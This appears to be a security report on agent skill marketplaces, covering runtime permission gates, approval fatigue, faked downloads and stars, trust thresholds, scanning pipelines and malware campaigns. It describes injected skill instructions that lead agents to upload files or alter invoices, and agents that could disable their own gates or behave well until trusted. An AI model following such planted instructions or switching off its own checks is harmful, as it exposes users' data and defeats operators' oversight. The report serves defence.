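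Permitted actions can also add up to harm, just as two harmless skills can together make a theft possible. In 22 of 60 runs of an experiment in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, an agent went beyond what its user had consented to, although each action was allowed. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that checked the actions together prevented all of these failures. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that run-time monitors are the most practical option so far but give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead.

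### Who writes the rules

With AgentBound, the user has to name each website and folder that a server may use. A company's security team can probably work these out, but someone who has just installed a personal agent may not know which websites a tool needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure it for each new capability.

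People also have a reason to make the rules too loose, because users notice immediately when a strict limit makes a task fail, but a limit that is too loose causes no trouble until an attack. After a few failed tasks, a user may allow every website.

An operator can reduce the work by writing limits for each kind of task instead of each tool. For example, it could create a scheduling session that can reach only the calendar service and has no shell or cloud credentials. Staff could then try any calendar skill in that session, even an unvetted one. At worst, the skill could misuse the calendar, which might still be serious for someone whose appointments are confidential.

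### When an agent can reach its own gate

A limit works only if the agent can't remove it. In a 1972 US Air Force study, James Anderson wrote that this kind of control must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Taneja and Weber concede that their gate only partly resists tampering. It runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with shell access could change the settings that make the gate run.

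The gate keeps signed records, which would reveal if somebody later altered the history, but they wouldn't prevent an agent from switching the gate off before its next action. An agent might do this without malice, by changing the settings while trying to fix an error or while following a skill's instructions.

The usual solution is to put the control somewhere the agent cannot access, such as under a different user account or on another machine. AgentBound and MAP both enforce their limits from outside the server they restrict. Both still depend on other software, and Bühler and colleagues note that a flaw in Docker, the program that runs AgentBound's containers, could let a server escape.

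### Prompts that people stop reading

Many of these systems ask a person to decide doubtful cases. After enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

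Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic included dangerous commands among the prompts. Hyrax reports that the testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and didn't get worse over the session.

Anthropic has since made automated review the default on most of its individual and team plans. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work with fewer interruptions, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so an operator would want a sandbox as a backup.

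Taneja and Weber's gate interrupted the agent 3.2 times per skill in their installation test. At that rate, a user who installed twenty skills would face 64 interruptions. Anthropic's testers had faced fewer than that by the time they were catching one dangerous command in twenty. About 85% of the interruptions concerned ordinary shell commands. If the operator let those run without approval, the user would face about ten interruptions, and the gate would still stop the most dangerous kinds of action.

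Asking users to approve larger decisions may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. An operator could ask users to approve the plan and then have a sandbox enforce its limits without asking again. The operator could also set the gate to require approval less often for actions that have gone well before, but would have to decide how many successes are enough.

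## Can a good record stand in for inspection?

An operator that stops asking for approval after enough successes is relying on its own record of what a tool or an agent has done on its systems. A tool also has a public reputation, based on its downloads, stars, reviews and the age of its publisher's account. This reputation is available when the operator first sees the tool, before it has any record of its own, but it is much easier to fake because it comes from strangers, some of whom may not be real.

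### How Windows treats an unknown file

Microsoft Defender SmartScreen, which checks downloaded programs on Windows, is a successful use of public reputation. When a user runs a download, SmartScreen looks up the file's hash and the publisher's signing certificate. If either has a bad reputation or none, Windows may warn the user. The warnings stop once enough people have installed the file without any sign of malicious behaviour. Microsoft gives no exact threshold, but says this can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installations.

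Judging a program by its reputation takes little effort because nobody has to read the program. Evidence also accumulates as the program is used, whereas human reviewers fall behind as a marketplace grows. An attacker gains little by repeatedly altering an unsigned file to avoid detection, because each altered copy has a new hash and starts as unknown.

Updates are harder to handle. An unsigned program loses its reputation with every new version, so even a security fix starts with a warning. A signed program can inherit the reputation of its publisher's certificate. Honest publishers then don't have to rebuild their reputation with each release, but if someone takes over a publisher's signing process, a harmful update inherits that reputation too.

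Early users also have to run a new file before it has a reputation, and the warning they see shows only that the file is unknown. The median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June 2026, so many skills there might never gain a reputation.

An installation can also look clean when it isn't. At its usual download rate, the harmful version of the unofficial Postmark server could have passed a threshold of a few hundred installations in the eight days before Koi exposed it.

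### Fake users and discarded names

Public reputation depends on different accounts belonging to different people. In a Sybil attack, one person controls many identities and uses them to outnumber everyone else. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as everyone having equal computing resources. A marketplace's operator could act as that authority, but according to Li and colleagues, no skill marketplace ties publishing to a verified identity, so one person can publish a skill, download it many times and praise it.

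A publisher with a bad record can also switch to a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, using a game in which players meet in random pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 points, and the partner loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can look up past actions under any name.

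If players can't change their names, the others can punish a cheat in the next round, so players have a reason to cooperate. If new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players can discourage this by making all newcomers "pay their dues", meaning established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to accept it. A new name is then worth less than an old one with a good record.

Honest newcomers pay these dues too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. The average payoff per round is at most about

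1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when names are permanent. If 10% of the players are new in each round, the group loses about 5% of its possible payoff. If 25% are new, it loses 14%. Distrust of newcomers is therefore likely to cost most in a fast-growing marketplace, where many honest publishers have no record yet.

Reputation systems work better in the game than they would in a tool marketplace. The game's public history shows every cheat, but a user whose skill secretly copies files may never find out. Cheating also gains a player only one extra point, while a thief who empties a cryptocurrency wallet may gain far more than any dues would cost.

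Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. On a tool marketplace, it could work like this:

1. The publisher creates a key pair for the pseudonym and disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number.
2. The publisher sends the disguised key to an intermediary, in a request signed with their real identity.
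3. The intermediary checks that this person has no pseudonym for the marketplace yet, then signs the disguised key.
4. The publisher removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the real key.

The intermediary knows the publisher has a pseudonym but not which one, although it might guess by watching which new name appears next. A banned publisher couldn't get a second identifier. This could partly address EFF's objection to Android's identity checks, because a developer could stay pseudonymous to the store and the public. But everyone would still have to prove their identity once, and a criminal could use someone else's identity.

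### Six million suspected fake stars

Many skills come from public GitHub repositories, and sellers offer GitHub stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns:

- An account stars one repository and does almost nothing else.
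- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within 30 days.

The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Some were on popular projects that probably hadn't bought them, since fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look normal. After excluding such cases, the researchers identified 18,617 repositories that had probably run fake-star campaigns. In July 2024, the worst month, these made up 16.66% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars.

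Outsiders can't prove that a particular star is fake, but there is good supporting evidence. About 90% of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most had probably used pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots as bait for malware. One repository posed as a blockchain application, but its code stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes.

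Checking account age wouldn't have helped much, because accounts in the coordinated groups had been active for about as long as ordinary accounts that give stars. ClawHub's early rule, which required a GitHub account at least one week old, would have been even easier to satisfy.

Fake stars worked poorly as advertising. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was followed by about 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but the effect then turned negative. Real stars attracted about five times as many new ones. This should discourage start-ups from buying stars, but it matters less to criminals. About 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, so their owners apparently didn't need lasting popularity.

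He et al. advise against using star counts alone for important decisions. They suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from established users, or show how many projects depend on a package. Of the packages they could link to fake-star campaigns, 70% had no other package in their registry depending on them.

### How to reach first place on ClawHub

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, published a harmless test skill on ClawHub and raised its download count above 4,000 by repeatedly sending the same request. The Stack reports that the skill topped the download chart and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

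By March, ClawHub's normal download process counted a user or internet address only once an hour for each skill. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the security firm bypassed this limit. ClawHub's programmers had accidentally given the public access to a function that increased the download counter, with no login or limit. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, then used the function to request more than 20,000 downloads. Within minutes, the skill ranked first in its category.

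Over the next six days the skill ran about 3,900 times, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name. Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find an email and calendar skill. The agent chose the test skill, explaining that it had the highest score, which ClawHub calculated partly from downloads. An agent that selects its own tools can therefore make the same mistake as a person, without anyone seeing the marketplace page.

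ClawHub fixed the function within 24 hours of Silverfort's report. The hourly limit was weak even without this flaw, because one address could still add 24 downloads a day. If ClawHub had no other checks, an attacker with 22 addresses would have needed only one day to match the median skill's 515 downloads.

Criminals have used the same method. Li and colleagues cite the security firm Mitiga, which saw automated accounts download malicious skills in bulk and post favourable reviews. They also cite AuthMind's report that one malicious skill ranked first in its category during the ClawHavoc campaign.

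### Skills that nobody rated

Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026 had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Of the unrated skills whose text they could analyse, about 84% showed signs of using at least one sensitive ability, such as running shell commands or accessing the network.

Even the few comments were an unreliable public record. During the study, ClawHub stopped displaying them and providing their text, so users and researchers could no longer read them.

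Xiong and Zhang then tested whether simple features of a skill predicted if it would still be listed later. They examined seven:

- number of downloads
- whether it had any stars
- whether it had more than one version
- number of versions
- number of files
- whether it contained scripts
- number of scripts

None of the seven was a reliable predictor, and downloads gave the most contradictory results. In random pairs of one skill that stayed listed and one that disappeared, the skill that stayed had more downloads about 40% of the time in the March data and about 60% of the time in the June data. Among the June skills that already existed in March, the figure was only about 32%. Part of the difference comes from age, since older skills have had longer to collect downloads.

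A marketplace that built a trust score on the March results would have had to reverse the effect of downloads on the score by June. Publishers could also raise such a score by adding files or releasing extra versions, without making the skill any safer.

Staying listed is an imperfect measure of safety, because a malicious skill can go unnoticed and an honest publisher can withdraw a good one. Only about 2.5% of the June skills had disappeared by July, so there were also few cases to study. The study therefore can't rule out that downloads are useful evidence of safety, but a marketplace would have to test that separately.

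### How many clean actions are enough?

An operator's own record avoids the problem of fake users. Taneja and Weber's gate counts consecutive approvals for each class of action and resets the count to zero after a rejection. When the count reaches a threshold, ten by default, the gate stops requiring approval for that class.

Basic probability shows how little ten approvals prove. Suppose each action fails with probability *e*, independently of the others. The probability of *N* clean actions in a row is then (1 − *e*)^*N*. To exclude a failure rate of *e* at 95% confidence, the operator needs a record so long that a tool with that failure rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

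(1 − *e*)^*N* ≤ 0.05

Solving for *N* gives

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *e*), rounded up.

For a 5% failure rate, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the operator needs 59 clean actions. With only ten, the operator can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, because a tool that fails that often would still complete ten actions without a failure about one time in twenty.

This doesn't mean that the next action has a 25.9% chance of failing. If every failure rate had seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of a failure on the next action after ten clean ones would be one in twelve, or 8.3%.

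Reaching 59 in a row usually takes many more than 59 decisions, because each rejection restarts the count. Let *E*(*N*) be the average number of decisions needed to get *N* approvals in a row. A tool first has to reach *N* − 1 approvals, then face one more decision, and with probability *e* it has to start again:

*E*(*N*) = *E*(*N* − 1) + 1 + *e* × *E*(*N*)

Starting from *E*(0) = 0, this gives

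*E*(*N*) = ((1 − *e*)^(−*N*) − 1) / *e*

The table shows results for a tool that fails at exactly the highest rate the operator will tolerate. Taneja and Weber suggested the example actions.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean actions needed in a row | Average number of decisions | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 | Editing documentation |
| 5% | 59 | 392 | Running an ordinary shell command |
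| 2% | 149 | 965 | Changing the packages a program uses |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 | None suggested |

A better tool, one that fails 1% of the time, would need about 81 decisions on average to reach 59 approvals in a row. In Taneja and Weber's installation test, the gate stopped about 2.7 ordinary shell commands per skill, so an operator would have to install about 143 skills to make the 392 decisions. They concede that the method is practical only for frequent actions with minor consequences.

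Restarting the count also weakens the guarantee, because the 95% confidence applies to a single attempt. A tool that fails 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of reaching 59 on its first attempt, but it will get there eventually if allowed to keep trying. A tool that fails 10% of the time would need about 5,000 decisions on average to get there. An operator should therefore consider all of a tool's past rejections as well as its current run of approvals. Taneja and Weber mention an alternative, a running estimate of the failure rate that includes each rejection without discarding the earlier history.

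### Why 59 is still too few

The formula treats each action as a separate test, but an agent's actions are often closely related. Suppose it makes 60 similar edits in six tasks, and the ten edits in each task are either all right or all wrong. If all 60 are approved, the operator still has only six independent tests, which can't rule out a failure rate of 39%.

A tool's approval record also depends on how attentive its reviewer was. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If 5% of a tool's actions are dangerous and its reviewer blocks them at that rate, the reviewer would reject only about 0.7% of all the tool's actions. The tool would then have a 67% chance of getting its first 59 actions approved, compared with 5% if the reviewer blocked every dangerous action.

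A careful reviewer doesn't completely solve this problem. Taneja and Weber point out that the record measures how the agent performs under review, while the operator needs to know how it will perform afterward. They know of no way to work that out from the record alone. An operator could get some evidence by continuing to check a random sample of actions after routine review ends.

Even a tool that fails only 0.5% of the time can be expected to fail five times in 1,000 unattended actions, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.3%. An operator that can accept only one failure a year has to base the failure rate it tolerates on how many actions the tool will perform that year.

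The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, but a malicious publisher can easily change the rate. The publisher can make a tool behave perfectly for 59 actions and steal data on the 60th. Raising the requirement to 598 actions would only delay the theft. The cloned skills that The Next Web describes turned malicious only after people trusted them, as did ShadyPanda's browser extensions.

An operator can limit this risk by tying the record to an exact version of the tool, so that every update starts with no record, as unsigned files do in SmartScreen. This has the same gaps as pinning, and it doesn't help if the tool contained harmful code from the start that was set to run on a certain date.

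Taneja and Weber's gate doesn't tie its counts to a particular tool. If an agent has earned permission to run shell commands in a repository, a skill installed the next day could use that permission without a record of its own. The operator could prevent this by restarting the relevant counts whenever it installs a new skill, but that would require many more decisions.

An operator's own record is therefore most useful for finding honest mistakes. If an agent often misunderstands instructions or edits the wrong file, reviewing 59 actions will probably reveal it. The review is much less useful for detecting whether a publisher is waiting for a chance to steal.

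### Actions that no record should unlock

Even after a clean record, the gate always requires approval for some actions, including running downloaded code, reading credentials, deleting files or repositories, changing who has access to a system, and releasing software to users. Taneja and Weber keep this requirement because a clean record can't make an irreversible action reversible.

A command that downloads and runs an installer can fetch different code each time, so a record of fifty safe installations with the same command is weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

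Employers do let people delete databases and release software because of their good record, but an employer knows who its employees are and can hold them responsible. The publisher of a skill may be anonymous and can return under another name. Asking for approval every time does lead people to stop reading the requests, but deletions and releases caused only a small share of the interruptions in the installation test.

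An operator can sometimes make an action safe enough to automate by making it reversible. If a company has a recent, tested backup, an agent that deletes the wrong table causes a delay instead of a permanent loss, so the company could reasonably take a good record into account. A backup doesn't help when a cloud key is stolen, because the thief can use the key before anyone replaces it.

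## How do today's agent marketplaces combine these checks?

Most agent marketplaces combine a publisher account, some scanning and a way to remove bad tools. They leave runtime limits to the agent's maker and its operator. For example, OpenClaw has an optional mode that first applies the operator's policy to each command and then reviews low-risk commands that the policy doesn't cover. This protection is part of the agent, so it doesn't apply when someone uses a ClawHub skill in a different agent.

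The table compares four open marketplaces with NVIDIA's catalogue of verified skills:

| Marketplace | Who may publish | Identity check | Scanning | Signing | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | Anyone with a GitHub account | The account | Outside scanners, ClawHub's own rules and an AI judge | Proposed, but not in place in May 2026 | ClawHub scans each version before release |
| skills.sh | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | None | Three outside services | Not required | The publisher edits the repository |
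| SkillsMP | Anyone with a public GitHub repository | None | None | Not required | The publisher edits the repository |
| Official MCP registry | Anyone who controls a repository or web domain | Proof of that control | None required | Not required | A remote server can change without a new entry |
| NVIDIA's catalogue | Publishers NVIDIA accepts | The skill card names the builder | Policy checks and scanning, sometimes with human review | Every skill | Each changed version needs a new signature |

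Yang and colleagues identify the three scanning services on skills.sh as Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan and Socket. SkillsMP indexes over four million skill files but doesn't scan any of them. Many of these skills are stored on GitHub, which doesn't scan a skill either when a publisher releases it with GitHub's command-line program. Arch Linux's copy of the program's manual, *gh skill publish*, lists checks on names and formatting.

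### ClawHub's pipeline

ClawHub has added the most to its process since the ClawHavoc campaign, when it relied on user reports and a minimum account age of one week. (A user's guide on ClawHub now gives the minimum as 14 days.) OpenClaw's *Publishing* and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describe the current steps:

1. The publisher uploads a version with an access token. ClawHub checks that the token is valid for that account and that the files are in order.
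2. ClawHub stores the version as "pending", which hides it from search and prevents downloads.
3. Scanners examine the files. They include NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard.
4. A language-model judge called ClawScan reads the skill along with the scanners' findings. Its main test is whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together.
5. ClawHub publishes the version unless the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time.

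ClawHub also rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect them.

The final decision depends heavily on the judge, ClawScan, because the scanners flag so many skills. In an audit of about 85,000 ClawHub skills, Yang and colleagues found that the scanner SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8%. ClawScan can overrule that advice, and it can also rate a skill malicious when no scanner has flagged it. Koc and colleagues report that this happened with 50 of the 206 skills ClawScan rated malicious. It relied on other evidence for those, such as where the skill came from and its moderation history.

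The judge also gave a "suspicious" rating to a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku television devices. The skill was genuine, but its description didn't make clear that it could take commands through the messaging service Telegram. The judge can therefore flag undisclosed access even when the publisher is reputable.

When a user installs or updates a community skill, the OpenClaw agent looks up ClawHub's verdict on it. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the agent refuses versions judged malicious, but if the verdict is "review", it only displays the findings and continues. Skills from official publishers skip this check. Users can also install skills listed on skills.sh, which OpenClaw labels "Not scanned by ClawHub", or copy skills directly from GitHub.

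### An honest PDF converter is hacked

Suppose an honest programmer publishes a skill called PDF Converter on ClawHub. It reads the PDF files in a folder, runs a conversion program and saves Word documents. A scanner may flag the program it runs, but ClawScan would probably pass the skill because reading files and running a conversion program fit its purpose.

Six months later, an attacker steals the programmer's ClawHub token. ClawHub's automated workflow for publishing skills from GitHub requires a token. Plugins can use trusted publishing instead, but ClawHub still advises plugin publishers to keep a token for some releases, so many of them will also have one that could be stolen.

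In version 1.1, the attacker could add a script that uploads every document to an outside server. A subtler option is to add one sentence instructing the agent to follow an online repair guide whenever a conversion fails. The guide is harmless while ClawHub scans the skill. Later, the attacker edits the guide to include an instruction to upload the whole folder.

| Step | Version with the uploading script | Version with the repair guide |
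|---|---|---|
| ClawHub checks the token | Accepted | Accepted |
| ClawHub scans version 1.1 | Probably blocked, because a PDF converter has no reason to upload documents | May pass |
| The agent looks up ClawHub's verdict | Refused if ClawHub rated it malicious | Installed if it passed |
| The company's allow-list permits only version 1.0 | Not installed | Not installed |
| A reviewer compares version 1.1 with 1.0 | Sees a new script | Sees a new web address |
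| The company's runtime policy blocks network access | The upload fails | The agent can't open the guide |

The agent's lookup adds little protection on a first installation, because it repeats ClawHub's verdict. Someone with a personal agent and no rules of their own therefore depends almost entirely on that verdict. A company with an allow-list also makes its own decision, which it can enforce in OpenClaw with an install policy that allows, warns about or blocks each installation. The force option can't override a block.

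The allow-list protects the company only until someone approves version 1.1, and a hurried reviewer might accept the repair guide as ordinary documentation. The runtime policy would stop the theft even if nobody recognised the guide as dangerous.

The attacker could do harm without a network connection, for instance by telling the agent to change the bank account number on every invoice it converts. ClawScan or the reviewer might detect that instruction. The runtime policy wouldn't stop it, because it has to let a converter write the finished document.

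### What got past the checks

ClawHub added VirusTotal and ClawScan after the first reports of malicious skills in February 2026. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available there between February and May:

- Two posed as trading assistants and delivered password-stealing programs for Macs.
- One, omnicogg, hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, since many scanners skip very large files.
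- One was money-radar, which sent users to paid links.
- One, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell it to outsiders once the price rose.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many malicious skills ClawHub blocked in those months, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the five skills, but they do show several weaknesses. ClawHub had passed one of the trading assistants and had no verdict on the other, although both contained the same kind of false prerequisite as the ClawHavoc skills.

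Under its current rules, ClawHub would keep a skill hidden if it had no verdict. It might also block Omnicogg, if the scanners now report an oversized file as a failed check. Neither change would stop a skill that passes the checks. Money-radar and letssendit didn't need conventional malware, so to catch them the judge also has to recognise a dishonest way of making money.

Several scanners can also miss the same attack. In November 2026, a skill from the TrojanPony campaign was still on skills.sh with passes from all three services. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the campaign's skills included a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and placed a malicious library beside it. The updater loaded the library and installed a Windows password stealer. Checking only the updater's signature would not have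 revealed the attack.

A scanner can also flag a threat that another marketplace has already dealt with. ClawHub removed a malicious skill called "clawhub" on 3 February. On 29 March, Socket rated a skill with the same name suspicious, according to skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026). That skill told users to open a password-protected archive or paste a script into the terminal. The skills.sh record points to OpenClaw's skills repository on GitHub, so the skill probably survived in the backup that kept deleted ClawHub skills.

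In the first half of 2026, the number of skills in public repositories that the security company ESET considered suspicious grew from about 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000 (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). The total number of skills also grew quickly in that period, so these increases don't by themselves show that skills became more dangerous.

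ESET labeled about 2.8% of the 900,000 skills it examined suspicious, while ClawScan gave that label to 37.8% of ClawHub's skills in May. The gap is probably due more to different standards than to different skills, because ClawScan uses the label for any skill a user should review before trusting it.

### Removal and installed copies

Once someone reports a malicious skill, marketplaces often remove it quickly. The delay before anyone notices can be much longer:

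| Case | Marketplace | Time available | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake "clawhub" tool, February 2026 | ClawHub | Removed the day after Snyk found it | A variant with nearly 100 installations |
| Omnicogg, March to May 2026 | ClawHub | At least six weeks after the security company JFrog exposed it | Unknown |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace | About 18 minutes | Data stolen from GitHub |
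| Copies of Paperclip's skills, July 2026 | skills.sh | 22 days after they turned harmful | Copies on users' machines and in other repositories |
| TrojanPony, from July 2026 | skills.sh and GitHub | One skill still listed in late November | 487 public repositories with the malware |

Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes the fake tool in the first row.

Even very quick removal can be too late. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, reports that attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor with about 2.2 million installations and a verified-publisher badge. GitHub identified the malicious version as the source of a break-in that exposed about 3,800 of its own internal repositories.

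The Paperclip case allows an unusually direct comparison between a skill marketplace and an older package registry. An attacker copied the official skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the copies on skills.sh from their first installations on 5 July. The attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July, when the leading copy was eighth on the marketplace's trending list. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August.

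The same attacker put two packages with a similar password stealer on PyPI, the public library of Python code. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. PyPI's faster detection may come from the researchers who watch for new packages there. The attacker's changes to the skills were also harder to see, because the malicious command was in a secondary file that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, so detection didn't end the exposure immediately.

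SkillsMP and skills.rest had no scanner to find malicious skills, so they also depended on outsiders to report them. Within 30 days they removed 93.6% of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. If some of those skills were harmless, as Yang and colleagues concluded, prompt removal also penalised honest publishers. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub lets banned publishers appeal, as the hacked programmer in the PDF example might need to do.

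None of these removals deleted a skill from a user's disk. ClawHub provides an uninstall command, but the user has to know about the problem and run it. OpenClaw's `verify` command looks up ClawHub's stored scan for the installed version, so a company could run it every night and delete any skill that ClawHub now rates malicious. This could shorten the time that a known malicious skill stays in use, though it wouldn't undo a theft.

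### Who pays for each check?

| Check | Who does most of the work | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Account and name checks | Marketplace and publisher | More publishers |
| Scanning | Marketplace | More tools and updates |
| Signing | Publisher | More updates, though software does most of the work |
| Allow-list | Operator | More tools in use, and their updates |
| Runtime policy | Operator, and users who answer prompts | More kinds of task, and more actions that need approval |
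| Removal | Marketplace and users | More malicious tools and installed copies |

A marketplace's scanning costs depend on how much outsiders upload. In June 2026, OpenClaw wrote that it was scanning thousands of releases a day, using millions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues' estimates for another scanner, skill-vetter, suggest that the choice of model also matters a lot. At 3,000 releases a day, one model they priced would cost about $1,300 a year and the most expensive about $550,000.

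Publishing is free, so an attacker can add to that bill by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills. Running every skill in an isolated environment would be more informative, but Koc and colleagues consider it difficult and expensive at marketplace scale.

An operator's costs depend on its own use, regardless of the marketplace's size. Its employees also spend time whenever a runtime policy requires their approval for an action.

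Operators can also scan skills themselves. The scanning program's page on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, explains how to run ClawHub's procedure with the operator's own VirusTotal and OpenAI accounts. This makes sense for a private skill or one from a marketplace that doesn't scan its skills, but for a public ClawHub skill it mostly repeats work that ClawHub can do once for everyone.

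Anthropic includes malware scanning only in a more expensive plan. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened a marketplace of skills and plugins to companies on its Team plan in February. In August it began scanning them for malicious code, but only for Enterprise customers, who must buy at least 20 seats. A company with ten employees would have to buy twice as many seats as it needs or review the code itself. Small companies are less likely to have security staff who can do this, so the restriction leaves out many of the customers who most need the scan.

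### Curated catalogues and open marketplaces

NVIDIA argues for a curated catalogue, in which it checks each skill before signing it. It says this adds the chain of trust developers expect while keeping the SKILL.md format open and portable. The operator also has a company to hold responsible, which is rarely the case with an anonymous publisher on ClawHub.

OpenClaw accepts that skills' reputation for insecurity "is earned", but it still allows open publishing. It argues that the risks are too new and change too quickly for one marketplace to handle alone, and it has released scan results for 67,453 skills so that others can build better scanners. OpenClaw also points out that many useful tools need passwords or permission to run commands. Its audits therefore show users how much access a skill has and leave many of the decisions to them.

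OpenClaw's approach gives users far more choice than NVIDIA's, but users must understand a warning such as "review" and act on it. NVIDIA's approach requires less of users, but someone who can't find a tool in a curated catalogue can copy one from GitHub, where it may not have been checked. Some of the benefit of curation therefore depends on the operator blocking other sources.

ClawHub already curates a small group within its open marketplace by designating some publishers as official. This spares well-known publishers unnecessary warnings, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to steal. Nx Console had a verified badge when attackers used it to reach GitHub. If attackers took over an official ClawHub publisher's account, the user's agent would install their update without the check it applies to skills from other publishers.
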